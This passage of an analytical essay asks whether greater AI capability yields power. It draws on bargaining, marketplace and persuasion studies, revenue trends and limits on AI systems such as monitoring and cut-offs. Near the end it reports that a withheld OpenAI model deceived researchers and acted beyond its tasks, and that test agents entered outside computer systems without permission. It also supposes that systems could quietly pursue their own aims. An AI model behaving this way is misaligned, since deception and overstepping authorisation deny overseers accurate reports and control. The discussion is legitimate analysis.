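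She expects a lack of rights and trust to hold AI systems back, and Narayanan and Kapoor want to make sure that it does. They argue that we should watch power rather than intelligence. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and people have gained it through technology while their brains stayed much the same. They divide the path to disaster into two steps. First, AI systems become more capable and so gain power, and then people lose control of them. Many safety researchers think nothing can prevent very capable systems from gaining power, so they try to give those systems good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is easier to keep the systems from gaining power, by giving each one access only to what its task requires, monitoring what it does, and installing automatic cut-offs. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that a system can't remove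 such limits by improving its own design, because the limits are outside it.

Their distinction between capability and power is the best single reply to the argument from human societies. In that argument, power follows automatically from capability, but it actually depends on other people's decisions. The reply works only if people keep the limits in place, and the AI Futures Project expects that they won't. It points out that hospitals were slow to adopt official AI tools, but individual doctors started asking ChatGPT, and 76% of doctors in one study used it for clinical decisions. In a survey of government employees, 51% said they used AI daily or several times a week. The group expects the most eager adopters to set the pace, above all AI companies, governments and armed forces. It also doubts that ordinary security measures would hold against a system much more capable than the people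 who designed them, just as a good password is little use against a national intelligence agency.

These surveys show that many people now give weight to AI systems' views. In the future Grace imagined in 2022, almost nobody did, and people generally treated the systems with suspicion. But a doctor who asks ChatGPT whether she has missed any risks in a treatment plan still signs the prescription herself. AI advice has spread quickly, and it gives a system influence over a decision without giving it property, a vote or a job.

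A system with no legal standing could gain a great deal by being exceptionally persuasive, so the prediction that AI won't outdo people at persuasion matters. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) tested a similar claim in an online quiz that paid players for correct answers. An AI model convinced players more often than human persuaders with a financial incentive did, including when the aim was to talk players into wrong answers that cost them money. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly object that the persuaders weren't professionals and that losing a small bonus is very different from giving up control of a company.

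Expecting AI to gain power through institutions is also in tension with expecting it to do away with them. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticise writers who expect very advanced AI to eliminate the faults of human institutions. If AI eliminated the institutions themselves, evidence about how courts, markets and companies reward intelligence would no longer apply.

### Who keeps the gains

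When a clever worker earns more, she gets the extra money because she can leave. If a firm pays an able programmer too little, a rival can hire her. An AI system that doubles a company's profits can't resign, and if another company wants to use it, that company pays the owner. The system's work can therefore be extremely profitable while the system itself receives nothing.

This has happened to people. Around 530, the emperor Justinian fixed official values for slaves by skill. An unskilled adult was worth 20 gold coins, a clerk 50 and a doctor 60. The market paid three times as much for a doctor's ability, and the owner collected the difference. (Some Roman slaves could keep part of what they earned and buy their freedom, which an owner might allow because it made them work harder.)

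An AI system also has a user, who is often not its owner. Suppose a system does work worth $1,000,000 a year to a hospital and costs $200,000 a year to run. How the hospital and the owner split the remaining $800,000 depends mostly on what rival systems can do.

| Competition | Price the hospital pays | Owner's profit | Hospital's gain | System's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other system can do the work | $1,000,000 | $800,000 | 0 | 0 |
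| A rival system does work worth 95% as much | $250,000 | $50,000 | $750,000 | 0 |
| Several systems are equally good | $200,000 | 0 | $800,000 | 0 |

The rival in the middle row could charge as little as $200,000 and leave the hospital $750,000 better off, so the owner of the best system can charge only $50,000 more. The best system is equally capable in every row. An owner gets rich from being far ahead of other owners, and if several companies stay close together, most of the benefit goes to users. The company with the best AI could therefore gain disproportionate influence without any AI having influence of its own. AI could also be enormously capable without either the systems or their owners gaining much.

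Grace expects the proceeds from AI systems' work to go mainly to the systems' owners, at least while the systems are only moderately more able than people. She thinks most systems won't receive wages, since they will work without them. But she thinks they could still gain some influence. For example, a system that writes advertisements might word them to slightly further an aim of its own without failing at the task.

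More control would pass to AI systems if owners stopped making decisions. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee human chief executives leaving most or all of the big decisions to AI. Such an executive would keep the salary, and the shareholders would keep the profits, but the system would choose which factories to close. If the system has no aims beyond giving good advice, it gains nothing, and the owners just have a better adviser. If it has other aims, it could pursue them with the company's money even though people still owned all the shares.

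## What stronger AI models have gained over weaker ones

Since 2025, researchers have made strong and weak AI models compete directly, which gives better evidence about what extra capability is worth than studies of people can. Bargaining over a price is a simple test because every dollar one side gains comes from the other.

### Bargaining

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models buy and sell 50 real products, including electronic devices, vehicles and property. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, with five different buyer budgets, for a total of about 20,000 negotiations. Both sides were told the retail price, but only the seller was told the wholesale price.

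When DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators, bargained with a copy of itself, the two settled on average 6% below retail. When GPT-3.5 or one of two small Qwen models did the selling, DeepSeek-R1 got discounts of 11 to 17%. When the weak models did the buying, they got only 3 to 5% off. In money, weak sellers received about 9.5% less than DeepSeek-R1 did, and weak buyers paid 1 to 2% more. (These averages come from just 39 cases that all the pairings completed, and since the average price was about $1.4 million, property dominates them.)

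The 9.5% is a fall in price, so profit falls by a larger percentage. If goods cost a merchant 80% of the usual price, selling them for 9.5% less cuts the profit nearly in half.

Weak buyers lost less than weak sellers partly because they could pay the retail price. Even a strong buyer got only 6% off from DeepSeek-R1, so a buyer that never haggled would have lost little, while a weak seller could lose much more. Some buyers still paid more than retail after revealing that they had a generous budget. Most shops sell only at the marked price, so a better negotiator has no advantage there.

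OpenAI's o3 held out for the best prices but lost many sales. GPT-4.1 made the largest total profit, 13 times as much as GPT-3.5, though that is less impressive than it sounds because GPT-3.5 sold at very thin margins. In a separate test of six Qwen models of different sizes, the larger ones got better deals as both buyers and sellers.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment with real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each received $100 and an AI agent, told the agent what they wanted to buy and sell, and left it to trade without them. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each agent had an even chance of running on Opus or on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The four markets produced 782 deals, but people exchanged goods for the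 deals in only one of the all-Opus markets. That market had 186 deals, worth just over $4,000.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so using the better model was worth 12 or 13% of the price. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

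If buyer and seller both switch from Haiku to Opus, the two advantages almost cancel and the estimated price rises by only 23 cents, so a better agent helps mainly when the other side doesn't have one. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each, but they may have taken those deals from people with Haiku. Weaker agents don't seem to have reduced trade overall, since the three markets that didn't count, two of which included Haiku, averaged 199 deals.

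The employees kept what their agents gained, with one exception. An agent whose user had told it to buy itself a present bought 19 ping-pong balls for $3, and Anthropic keeps them in its office on the model's behalf.

People with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice that they had done worse. On a seven-point fairness scale centered on 4, participants rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. If customers can't tell a stronger agent from a weaker one, they have little reason to pay more for the stronger one, and its developer may earn little from the difference. But the participants were volunteers from the company that sells both models, and people spending their own money might examine their deals more closely.

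### A market with hundreds of agents

In Project Deal, the best model won fairly consistently. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) found a less consistent pattern in a simulated market built at Microsoft. In the larger version, 100 agents shopped on behalf of customers among 300 businesses, each with its own agent. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating. The purchase had value only if it met every requirement, and the customer's gain was that value minus the price.

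When shopping agents received the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result, so a more capable model could have gained almost nothing.

When agents had to search for themselves, they did worse, and newer models weren't always better. Expanding the list of search results from 3 businesses to 100 lowered customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, but by 44% with the newer GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it may have been able to do much better. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned.

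Every model also tended to accept the first offer it received, choosing it 60 to 100% of the time and hardly ever choosing the third. A business with a fast agent could therefore beat one with a better or cheaper product, and a cleverer agent that took longer to reply would have lost sales. The market's designer could change this with a simple rule, such as holding all offers for a minute before showing them to the customer's agent.

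### Persuasion

A 2025 study in *Science* by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues measured how well 19 language models changed the political opinions of nearly 77,000 people. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the computation used to train them. But training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. If a model shifts opinion by 8 points, a 50% improvement adds 4 points. At 1.6 points per tenfold increase, getting the same 4 points from a larger model would take about 300 times as much training computation. Someone with a middling model and good training methods could therefore be more persuasive than someone with the most capable model.

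*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with a person or an AI arguing for it, without being told which, and then rated it again. The table gives the average change in agreement compared with a chat about something unrelated.

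| Human persuader | Change in agreement, points | AI's lead, points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Online workers who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had up to three weeks' notice, paid research time and a chance to win £1,000. They were 3.6 points more persuasive than ordinary people, and AI was 4.6 points more persuasive than the debaters. This is strong evidence that it is possible to be more persuasive than expert humans, at least in a text chat.

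AI's lead over human debaters in persuasion came mostly from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The total number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. The unrestricted models made about 37 claims per conversation, and the restricted ones about 12.

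This advantage seems to come more from producing claims quickly than from understanding more deeply, although having 37 relevant claims ready on any topic is also an ability. The chat software exaggerated the difference a little, because people couldn't paste in prepared answers or type while they waited for a reply. AI's lead might also be smaller in a spoken conversation, where nobody can deliver 300 words in a second.

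In another test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence. Because the canvassers were professionals, the result counts somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion. But that prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests, and giving a few pence to a children's charity is hardly against the giver's interests.

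Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was too small to detect. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A single conversation is therefore a weak source of power, though a system that talks to the same people every day might have a more lasting influence.

In the donation test, as in Project Deal, the benefit went to the party the model was working for, in this case the charity. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that rival campaigns could use equally good models, and their advantages would then tend to cancel. The company that supplies the models would still have influence, because it decides which positions they argue for.

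### Revenue and capability over time

People also pay for AI models, so revenue is another measure of what capability is worth. The AI Futures Project reported in August 2026 that the revenue of the leading AI company had risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, calculates the index from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. Like *g*, it summarises performance on many different tests in a single number. The basic assumption is that

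expected score on a benchmark = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *k* is how sharply scores rise with capability. Models take overlapping sets of tests, so Epoch can estimate all of these together and compare an old model with a new one even if they never took the same test. It then converts *C* to a convenient scale. The zero point is arbitrary, so a score of 150 doesn't mean 20% more capability than a score of 125.

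Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 that month, and its o3 scored 147.1 seven months later. The scores are uncertain by a few points either way.

Revenue grew steadily over the same years, which makes it very hard to tell how much of the growth came from capability. Suppose that

log₁₀ revenue = *c* + *α* × score + *δ* × years

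where *α* is the effect of capability and *δ* is the effect of everything else that grows with time, such as the number of people who have learned to use AI. The AI Futures Project puts the recent rise in the score at 15 points a year, and says that Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold a year for several years. A tenfold rise adds 1 to the logarithm, so 15*α* + *δ* must equal 1. The data fit if capability explains all the growth (*α* = 1/15, *δ* = 0), but they fit just as well if it explains none of it (*α* = 0, *δ* = 1).

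If capability explains all of the growth in revenue, a company 15 points ahead of another at the same date should earn ten times as much. If it explains half of the growth, the leader should earn 3.2 times as much, and if it explains none, the two should earn the same. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that revenue also depends on other things, such as profit margins and how much of its computing power a company uses to serve customers. It uses the relationship between capability and revenue to forecast when AI will be able to replace programmers. For that purpose, it may not matter much which cause is responsible for the growth, as long as both continue.

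You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, distinguish progress from diffusion, meaning the spread of existing technology to more users and uses. They expect revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew from $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 to about $105 billion by August, or about 17% a month.

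Little of the recent growth seems to have come from businesses trying AI for the first time. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) cites figures from Ramp, which tracks spending through business cards and invoices. The share of businesses paying for AI rose by only 0.4 percentage points in August, to 56.1%, so the number of paying businesses grew by less than 1%. Existing customers must have been spending more, perhaps because the models could do more work, or because customers had found more uses for what the models could already do.

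### Companies at the same date

Comparing companies at one date removes the effect of time. The AI Futures Project puts the best Chinese models about seven months behind the leaders on Epoch's index, or roughly 9 points. If revenue rises tenfold per 15 points, a company 9 points behind should earn about a quarter as much as the leader. OpenAI was earning about $21 billion a year at the end of 2025, so a leading Chinese developer should have been earning about $5 billion. But according to You and Bye, apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, every company that mainly develops models, including the Chinese ones, was earning less than $1 billion a year in late 2025 or 2026.

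This gap in capability therefore went with a much larger gap in revenue than the trend over time predicts. This may be because customers want the best model and pay little for the next best, as audiences do in Rosen's account of superstars. But distribution, price and trust could also explain much of the revenue gap. OpenAI had ChatGPT's enormous audience, many Chinese developers let anyone download their models free, and some Western companies won't send their data to a Chinese supplier. The comparison is also rough, because the best Chinese models may come from large technology companies that You and Bye didn't count.

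OpenAI and Anthropic are closer in capability, but Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster. OpenAI's roughly doubled between the start of 2026 and August, to over $40 billion a year, while Anthropic's rose from $9 billion to a reported $65 billion by the end of July. If the tenfold rule held for each company separately, Anthropic's models would have improved by about 13 points in seven months and OpenAI's by about 4. Epoch's trend for the best models implies about 8 points over the same period.

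Accounting explains part of the difference in the totals, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms as revenue and OpenAI counts only its own share. You and Bye also suggest that coding agents crossed a threshold around the time Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Before such a threshold, a better model may bring in little extra money because someone still has to redo its work. Once customers can rely on the result, a small improvement may bring in a great deal.

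Competition and cheaper models also reduce what a given level of capability earns. In October 2026, less than two months after GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Terra matches Astra on a test of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token (a short piece of text). Astra remained the better choice for the hardest programming. A company that reached Astra's level in October could no longer charge Astra's original price for most work, so customers would get most of the benefit of its progress.

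Among the strongest models, a slightly better one can still sell for much more. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian-language news report, says that GPT-6.2 Astra costs four times as much per token as GPT-6.2 Sol, though Sol scored less than 0.5% lower on a programming test. OpenAI released both models in November. Customers who pay for Astra presumably have harder problems than the ones in the test.

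These revenues don't measure what customers gain. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn't address the biggest question*, reports that OpenAI's own research found no correlation between companies' use of AI and their revenue per employee. This is a reason not to treat the suppliers' growth as proof that AI has made its users much richer. AI could still be useful to these companies, because revenue per employee depends far more on the industry than on software, and competition may force them to pass savings on to their own customers.

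### Withholding the most capable models

A developer earns nothing from the public on a model it refuses to release, however capable the model is. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. The level covers systems that can attack well-protected targets with little or no human help, and OpenAI's rules require safeguards for such models even during development. The company released Astra that month, but Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities.

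OpenAI cancelled its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October and which it expected to be much better at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what it had done.

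Here greater capability went with less access, because OpenAI didn't trust the model. Grace expected distrust to hold AI systems back in this way. OpenAI now advertises reliability as well as capability, and says Terra is more likely than its predecessor to stay within the task and admit what it couldn't do.

During 2026, AI agents under test also entered other organisations' computer systems without permission, so a capable system can exploit networked institutions without being given access. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI briefly stopped training its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of external limit.

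The restrictions didn't last long. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and a few days before Anthropic's planned initial public offering. InfoCity reports that the new model is also at the Critical level in cybersecurity, and that it is the first publicly released OpenAI model rated "High" for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI tightened its filters and monitoring, but ordinary subscribers can use the model. They could already use Terra, which OpenAI had rated Critical in October and priced for routine work such as reading invoices.

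OpenAI decided to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra in September and to release a more capable model in November. No court or regulator made either decision, and OpenAI stood to earn money from releasing Astra. In human institutions, the people who decide whether to give someone power are often not the ones who profit from that person's work. For example, a court can remove a company director even if the shareholders are happy with the profits.
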